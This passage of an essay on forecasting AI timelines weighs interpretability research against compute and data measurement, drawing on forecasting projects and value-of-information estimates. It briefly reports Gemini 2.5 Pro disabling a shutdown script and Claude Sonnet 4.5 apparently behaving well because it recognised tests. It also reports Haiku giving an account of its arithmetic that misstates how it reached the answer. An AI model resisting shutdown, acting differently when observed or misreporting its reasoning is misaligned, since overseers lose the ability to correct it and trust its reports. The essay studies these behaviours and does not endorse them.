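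Counting features would give an even lower figure, with 3% or less of them found. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. He expects that a model also contains millions of circuits, of which researchers had found only a small number by hand.

These gaps make it hard to use the method as evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a model performs some operation, and a 25% chance that the method would reveal it on any given prompt if so. The 25% is only illustrative, since the share of prompts that gave insight is not a detection rate. If researchers examine one prompt and find nothing, the probability that the model performs the operation falls from 50% to about 43%. If they find nothing on ten prompts and the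 misses are independent, it falls to about 5%. But the misses are unlikely to be independent, because if the operation depends on how the model directs its attention, the method could miss it every time.

Long tasks are harder still, because each graph explains only one token. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can usually get the overall picture from a graph in an hour or two, before checking it with experiments. A reasoning model might write 10,000 tokens while working on a hard problem, and studying them all at an hour each would take about five years of full-time work. Researchers would have to automate most of this work or find a good way to choose which tokens to study.

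Researchers could instead read the reasoning that a model writes out, which takes much less work and is sometimes enough. When Google DeepMind researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, its written reasoning suggested that the cause was confusion about which instruction took priority. After they made the priority clear in the prompt, the model complied every time.

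But what a model writes can misrepresent how it got an answer. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described carrying the one and didn't mention its rough estimate. Lindsey and colleagues also gave it a calculation involving the cosine of a large number and suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, so Haiku worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. A forecaster who read only the text would think Haiku could calculate the cosine.

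Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap", their term for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, may widen as models grow. The gap is likely to be largest for the newest models, which forecasters most need to understand because they are the closest to whatever comes next.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In late 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. Nanda explained the decision the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, chooses a measurable proxy task on today's models, and uses whichever method works, whether or not it involves model internals.

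One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for most of 2024. In the first half of that year, it tried to improve how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. Nanda said he hadn't learned much from this, because nobody knew what a better score would allow them to do. The team learned more once it tried the technique on practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. But when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods, such as a linear probe or adding a single direction to the activations, worked better.

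Another reason was that a very simple method had worked without a detailed account of the network. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The team thinks networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also matter for performance. It believes most successes in interpretability have come from the legible part, with little progress on the rest. A safety researcher may be able to work around the messy part, but a forecaster would find this harder, because the difference between this year's model and last year's could lie largely in heuristics that nobody can explain.

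Some critics thought the team was giving up too much. One repeated the argument that nobody can foresee the uses of a breakthrough, and objected to judging research by whether it will produce useful results within ten years. On this view, researchers who test every project on a task they can measure today will miss the deeper theory that would explain intelligence. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that people can reduce risks without understanding intelligence from first principles. A long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability complained instead that the outcome had been foreseeable and that the field had spent too many years on the approach.

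The team accepts part of the first objection. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven research the field should do, but they say some should continue. They also can't rule out that full reverse-engineering would work with more time. Their argument is about where an additional researcher would be most useful, given that advanced AI may arrive fairly soon. Some people expect advanced AI to be very different from language models, but the team replies that the first dangerous systems will probably look much like today's. They admit that it is hard to tell which findings will transfer, and that much of the field's work doesn't transfer well.

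Amodei was more hopeful about the ambitious goal. Shortly after the Haiku study appeared, he bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most problems in a model by 2027. But he also worried that very powerful AI would come first. If both of his estimates are right, a reliable way to read a network's abilities will arrive too late to help forecasters predict when very powerful AI will be built.

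## How researchers decide which disagreements matter

Research can improve timeline forecasts only if it finishes in time and answers a question that would change those forecasts. Researchers have looked for such questions by asking forecasters what would change their minds and by reviewing where existing forecasts are weakest.

### Facts, models and weights

Cotra (2021), in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session held a few months after she released her draft, described three reasons why two people might disagree about timelines:

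- One of them knows more facts about a parameter. Someone who has studied hardware might show that optical computing will bring faster progress than the other person assumed. If the work is good, the other person will often just adopt the new number.
- One has modelled something in more detail, such as early AI systems earning money that developers reinvest in research. The other may hesitate, because two simplifications in the old model could have been cancelling each other out, but persuasion is often possible.
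- They give different weights to debatable hypotheses, such as the biological anchors. People find it hard to explain where these weights come from, so arguments about them make slow progress.

In Cotra's experience, most large and lasting disagreements about timelines come from the weights. Changing someone's weights could change their forecast a lot, but it often takes long conversations, and an argument that works on one person may fail on the next. Correcting facts is more reliable but has a more moderate effect. Cotra thought people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, put too little effort into facts and models. She thought they were right that the weights were the main source of disagreement, but perhaps underestimated how hard they are to change.

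Her median was about 2050, and she was replying to a forecaster whose median was about 2032. She thought they disagreed mainly about how much weight to give to long training horizons. She had also argued that if much less compute were enough, the slightly weaker systems of the day should already have been earning more money, but he found this less persuasive than she did. She suspected that research on how suddenly AI would improve might shorten her timeline more than research on timelines would.

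Research on inputs such as compute and data mostly corrects factual estimates. Some of it also improves forecasting models, as Davidson did by letting AI speed up research before it could fully automate it. Research on internals mainly concerns the probabilities forecasters give to different scenarios, such as current methods failing altogether. If it succeeded, it would turn disputes about these probabilities into disputes about facts, which are easier to settle. It hasn't done so yet, as the dispute over the Othello network shows.

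Events since 2021 suggest that correcting facts can be more than moderately useful. Crox moved the median of Davidson's model by 13 years just by using measured rates. For comparison, Cotra and her questioner were only about 18 years apart.

Another participant in the session raised the problem of looking for lost keys under the lamppost because the light is better there. Cotra said she spent most of her effort on specific assumptions that might be wrong, because they suggest which way to move a forecast, which general doubts about prediction rarely do. Her approach is practical, but it risks neglecting important questions that are harder to study. Research on inputs carries the same risk, since it is attractive partly because inputs are easy to count.

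### Asking forecasters what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find cruxes systematically. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project from April and May 2023 with 22 participants who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The 11 "concerned" participants, who were specialists, gave a median probability of 25%. The 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters (people with excellent records on shorter-term questions), gave a median of 0.1%.

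The groups spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. They learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly converged. The concerned group's median ended at 20% and the other group's at 0.12%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because attention to AI risk had grown after GPT-4's release.

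One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer should narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be strong cruxes.

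Rosenberg and colleagues point out that if any single question could be expected to settle a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. The same applies to s, the chance that current methods suffice. Suppose one forecaster puts s at 90% and another at 10%, and both accept that a planned study of internals has an 80% chance of giving the right answer. Whatever the study finds, the gap between them will shrink only from 80 points to about 67, or by a sixth. If the study has a 60% chance of being right, the gap will shrink by less than 2%. A forecaster near 50% would move much further, so such research is more useful to undecided people than to those already arguing.

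The project also found that the groups differed in what they count as evidence. Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with several steps and wanted real demonstrations. Forecasting a date from the study of a circuit takes many steps, so such sceptics would probably find the argument unconvincing even if the study were sound.

These results are about risk more than dates, and the two groups agreed about some dates. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and concerned participants gave 88%. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2450, while the concerned participants' was 2045. Much of the apparent disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive may therefore be about what happens afterwards, which neither better compute estimates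 nor studying the circuits in today's networks would settle.

In a related project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to produce better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked which events would significantly change each person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, then turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

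McCaslin and colleagues used these answers to calculate how much each person should expect a question's outcome to change their forecast, as a percentage of the largest change any question could produce. A question about an alarming event scores low if the event almost certainly won't happen. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

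Even so, the scores were low. The best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.3%. One about revenue from deep learning scored 1.7%, and a popular website question about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%. That last question is close to a timeline question, yet even a perfect answer to it would hardly have changed these eight people's view of extinction risk, about which they were fairly sceptical. Experts cared more about advanced capabilities, though the samples were too small for a firm comparison.

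Superforecasters may also be poor judges of which AI developments matter. Sarma and colleagues describe forecasting contests run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which both superforecasters and AI experts underestimated progress on benchmarks. By the second year the experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

Someone could apply these methods to timelines by asking forecasters how their median date would change if, say, algorithms turned out to improve tenfold a year, or if a study of network internals correctly predicted a new ability. But *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that long lists of conditional questions are a limited way to compare people, because people often disagree as a result of seeing the world differently. It suggests that one person could instead fill in their own probabilities in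 another's breakdown of the problem.

Two forecasters using the formula with s, F and G from the first section might agree about everything reasoning models can do, but only one of them might count the training behind those models as a current method. They would then give different values for s without disagreeing about any fact. It would be useful to check for this before commissioning a study to estimate s.

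### What the research agendas include

Recent research agendas for forecasting mostly recommend better measurement. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody can score forecasts of human-level AI until it arrives, and that skill at short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. They add that small teams built the influential models, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them. They also cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts.

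Sarma and colleagues propose an agenda with five parts: independent tests of forecasting models, contests on milestones six months to two years away, more durable tests of capability, models of how AI spreads through the economy, and early warning of rapid gains. None of these involves studying network internals, even though they consider whether current methods are sufficient to be arguably the central disagreement. They expect the best evidence on that question to come from training runs costing $10 billion or more. If the resulting models do well on unfamiliar reasoning, questions about cause and effect, and long problems, current methods look sufficient.

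This would be good evidence, but a forecaster who waits for a $10 billion model will learn what it can do at about the same time as everybody else. Sarma and colleagues also want tests that can distinguish real generalisation from sophisticated interpolation between training examples, and they call designing such tests an unsolved problem. Research on internals could help, because it can sometimes show whether a network uses a general procedure or many narrow rules.

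Genewein and colleagues, whose main subject is progress beyond human-level AI, propose forecasting models built from broad quantities such as the cost of a FLOP, the efficiency of algorithms and AI's productivity in particular industries. Researchers would model how these affect one another, run many versions, look for thresholds that distinguish one future from another, and keep updating the estimates. Genewein and colleagues mention mechanistic interpretability as a way to check whether a system is aligned with human values. But they also ask how much the features missing from today's architectures reveal about future paradigm changes, and whether training on human data confines AI to human concepts, and studies of network internals could help answer both questions.

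Genewein and colleagues give a reason for putting measurement before theory. Even when a problem is provably too hard to solve exactly, a good approximation often takes much less computation. No computer could search every line of play in chess, but programs still beat every human player. The researchers think that for many problems, the only way to learn how good the approximations are may be to find them and run them. If so, theoretical limits on what networks can compute exactly would often be poor evidence about which jobs they can do.

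*AI Forecasting Research Ideas*, a quick, informal list by Sevilla, Ho and Heim of Epoch AI, describes 19 projects for students and interns and rates their difficulty. Three of the four easy ones involve inputs: the length of training runs, trends in computer memory, and how much of the world's computing power each type of chip supplies. None would examine a network's internals. This is weak evidence against studying internals, since forecasters naturally suggest projects they know how to do.

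The list does include another way to estimate the chance of a new approach. A researcher would compile past changes of paradigm in AI and use a rule from Laplace to estimate how often they happen. In the simplest version, if a field has had k such changes in n years, the chance of one in the next year is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

With two changes in 30 years, that is about 9%. This estimate depends on what counts as a change of paradigm, and a new approach might not be the one that human-level AI needs. But Sevilla and colleagues rate the project as only medium difficulty, and it bears directly on G. Neither measuring inputs nor studying internals helps much in estimating G.

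### A few assumptions that decide the date

Some critics argue that refining compute and data estimates is largely a waste of time. They say that once a forecaster has made a few large assumptions, such as whether computer chips will keep improving at their historical rate and whether AI could improve its own software explosively, careful estimates hardly change the predicted date.

Cotra's model partly supports this. Changing her spending assumptions moved the probabilities by only a few points, because the compute requirement was so uncertain. But the rate of algorithmic progress also looked like a secondary estimate in 2020, and correcting it has since had a very large effect, so forecasters can't always tell in advance which assumptions matter.

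The complaint also supports studying internals less than it first seems to. Whether chips keep improving is a question about inputs. Whether software could improve explosively is also largely a question about inputs, because it depends on the returns to research. Forecasters can study both without looking inside a network. The complaint is a good reason to work on important assumptions first, but s is the main one that research on internals could address.

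### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much answering a question should improve a decision or forecast. A forecaster might use it to compare studying network internals with refining compute and data estimates.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that current methods suffice. If they do, transformative AI arrives in five years on average, with a standard deviation of three years. If they don't, it arrives in 25 years on average, with a standard deviation of ten. One measure of the forecast's uncertainty is its variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

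variance = s · 3² + (1 − s) · 10² + s(1 − s) · (25 − 5)²

= 4.5 + 50 + 100 = 154.5

Of this total, 4.5 comes from uncertainty about the date if current methods suffice, 50 from uncertainty about the date if they don't, and 100 from uncertainty about whether they suffice.

Research on inputs mainly affects the 4.5. If it halved the first standard deviation, to 1.5 years, and left the average at five, it would remove about 3.4. A study of internals would instead affect the 100. If it identifies the right hypothesis with probability a, whichever one is true, the expected reduction is

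100 · (2a − 1)²

| Result of the research | Variance removed |
|---|---|
| Halves the first standard deviation | 3.4 |
| Identifies the right hypothesis 60% of the time | 4 |
| Identifies the right hypothesis 80% of the time | 36 |
| Halves both standard deviations | 41 |

So a study only a little better than a coin toss would be worth slightly more than a large improvement in the date estimates for the case where current methods suffice. A study that was right 80% of the time would be worth about ten times as much. But if research on inputs could halve both standard deviations, the study would have to be right about 82% of the time to be worth as much as that research.

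But 37.5 of that 41 comes from narrowing the forecast for the case where current methods fail, which measuring compute probably wouldn't do. The example also overstates the value of input research by holding both averages fixed, when real measurements usually move them, sometimes further apart. Allowing for this halves the expected reductions from input research, to about 1.7 and 20. A study of internals would then match the larger figure if it were right about 73% of the time.

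These numbers depend heavily on the forecaster's initial estimate of s. If a forecaster puts s at 90%, a study that is right 80% of the time removes only about 6, roughly as much as halving the first standard deviation would. A study that is right 60% of the time removes about 0.5.

Nobody knows how accurate such a study would be. The 80% figure is a hope, because no internal measure chosen in advance has yet beaten the best behavioural test at revealing a new ability. A behavioural test of how well skills carry over to unfamiliar work would be worth just as much in this calculation if it were equally accurate, and it might be cheaper.

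### When a better forecast changes a decision

A narrower forecast has practical value only if somebody acts differently because of it. If U is how good the outcome is, the value of information to someone choosing between actions is

(expected U of the best action after seeing the result) − (expected U of the best action now)

This differs from the measure that McCaslin and colleagues used, which counts any expected change in belief whether or not it affects a choice.

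Suppose a funder must choose between a programme that produces results quickly and one that trains new researchers and takes 15 years to produce results. The table gives invented scores for how much good each would do.

| Programme | If current methods suffice | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 5 |
| Slow | 2 | 10 |

With s at 50%, the fast programme has an expected score of 7.5 and the slow one 6, so the funder chooses the fast one. The slow programme is better only if s falls below about 38%. A study that is right 60% of the time would move s to 60% or 40%. This would reduce the variance, but the funder would choose the fast programme either way, so the study has no value to this funder.

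A study that is right 80% of the time has an even chance of lowering s to 20%. The slow programme would then score 8.4 and the fast one 6, so the study is worth 1.2 on average. But a funder who starts with s at 90% would switch only if the study were right at least 94% of the time.

Halving the first standard deviation would not help with this choice, because the scores depend only on which hypothesis is true. It could greatly help someone decide whether to start a four-year project that has to finish before transformative AI arrives. Research that halved the standard deviation would typically move the average estimate of five years up or down by about 2.6 years, easily enough to change that decision.

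Forecasters disagree about how often decisions depend on timelines. The person who questioned Cotra doubted that moving everyone's median from 2050 to 2032 would matter much, because people choose their work mainly by how tractable and neglected a problem is and how well it suits them. But he thought people who believed one date when the other was true would make serious strategic mistakes. Cotra agreed that many individuals might not change course, but thought others should, especially early in their careers. The shift would also change the priorities of her employer, Open Philanthropy.

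Sarma and colleagues separate government policies that make sense on any timeline from those that depend on a particular one. Technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems are useful whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if it comes early, while waiting to see how jobs change makes sense if it comes later. Sarma and colleagues also think security measures should respond to capabilities that AI has already demonstrated. On this view, better forecasting is useful mainly because it helps officials decide what to watch and when to reconsider, and the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little in practice.

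If they are right, many governments need early warnings more than precise dates. Halving a standard deviation of three years would help these governments less than learning which observations distinguish one future from another. That makes investigating s more useful, but it also makes forecasting contests on near-term milestones and regular capability tests more useful, and neither requires anyone to explain a network.

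### Cost, speed and the risk of speeding up AI

The comparison so far leaves out cost. Under the original assumptions, a study of internals that was right 80% of the time could cost ten times as much as halving the first standard deviation and still remove slightly more variance for the money. If it were right only 60% of the time, it could cost no more than about 1.2 times as much before it became the worse value. A forecaster therefore needs a rough estimate of the study's accuracy before deciding whether its cost is reasonable. A cheap pilot in which researchers try to predict a few abilities in advance might be a better first step than a large programme.

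Delay may matter more than cost. If the dates in the example follow a bell curve, a two-year study would finish too late in about 16% of the cases where current methods suffice, and a ten-year study would finish too late in about 95% of them. If transformative AI had not arrived after ten years, anyone who had just waited would put s at about 5%, so the study would add little. Amodei's estimate that interpretability will become reliable in five to ten years is therefore discouraging for this use. Many measurements of inputs take months, and forecasters can repeat them as conditions change.

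Some people also worry that research on internals would speed up AI. Investigating which architecture will reach transformative AI first, or why current ones fall short, could give developers simple ways to improve their systems. In the most extreme case, researchers who understood a language model would see how to build a better one directly from its main parts, using far less compute.

If a finding let developers reach the same performance with half the compute, it would be equivalent to a gain of 0.3 orders of magnitude in compute. At a growth rate of 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, that would bring every later milestone forward by roughly three months. One such finding hardly matters next to the uncertainty in the forecast, but several could shorten the time people have to prepare by more than a year.

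Others reply that anyone who wanted more efficient models would gain much more from ordinary capabilities research. They think that making training more efficient requires a different level of understanding from explaining how a network generalises. This seems plausible, and it suggests that developers won't rely mainly on interpretability for faster progress. But interpretability researchers would be working alongside those developers, so anything useful they published would still add to overall progress. The orbit experiments are a small example, because discovering that the network had a poor map of space led Liu and colleagues to a better way of training it.

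Research on inputs carries a similar risk. Forecasters rely on scaling laws, but Sevilla and colleagues note that developers also use them to train large models more efficiently. Hoffmann and colleagues' work on balancing model size and data is an example. Forecasts can also speed up AI. Sarma and colleagues warn that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, and compare this to Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and became a target for the industry.

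Researchers could reduce the risk by publishing a prediction while keeping the mechanism behind it private. This would work for recording successes and failures, since outsiders can check whether an ability appeared when predicted. It would be less useful for changing how much weight people give to debatable hypotheses, because sceptics have little reason to give up a long-held view for an explanation they can't see.
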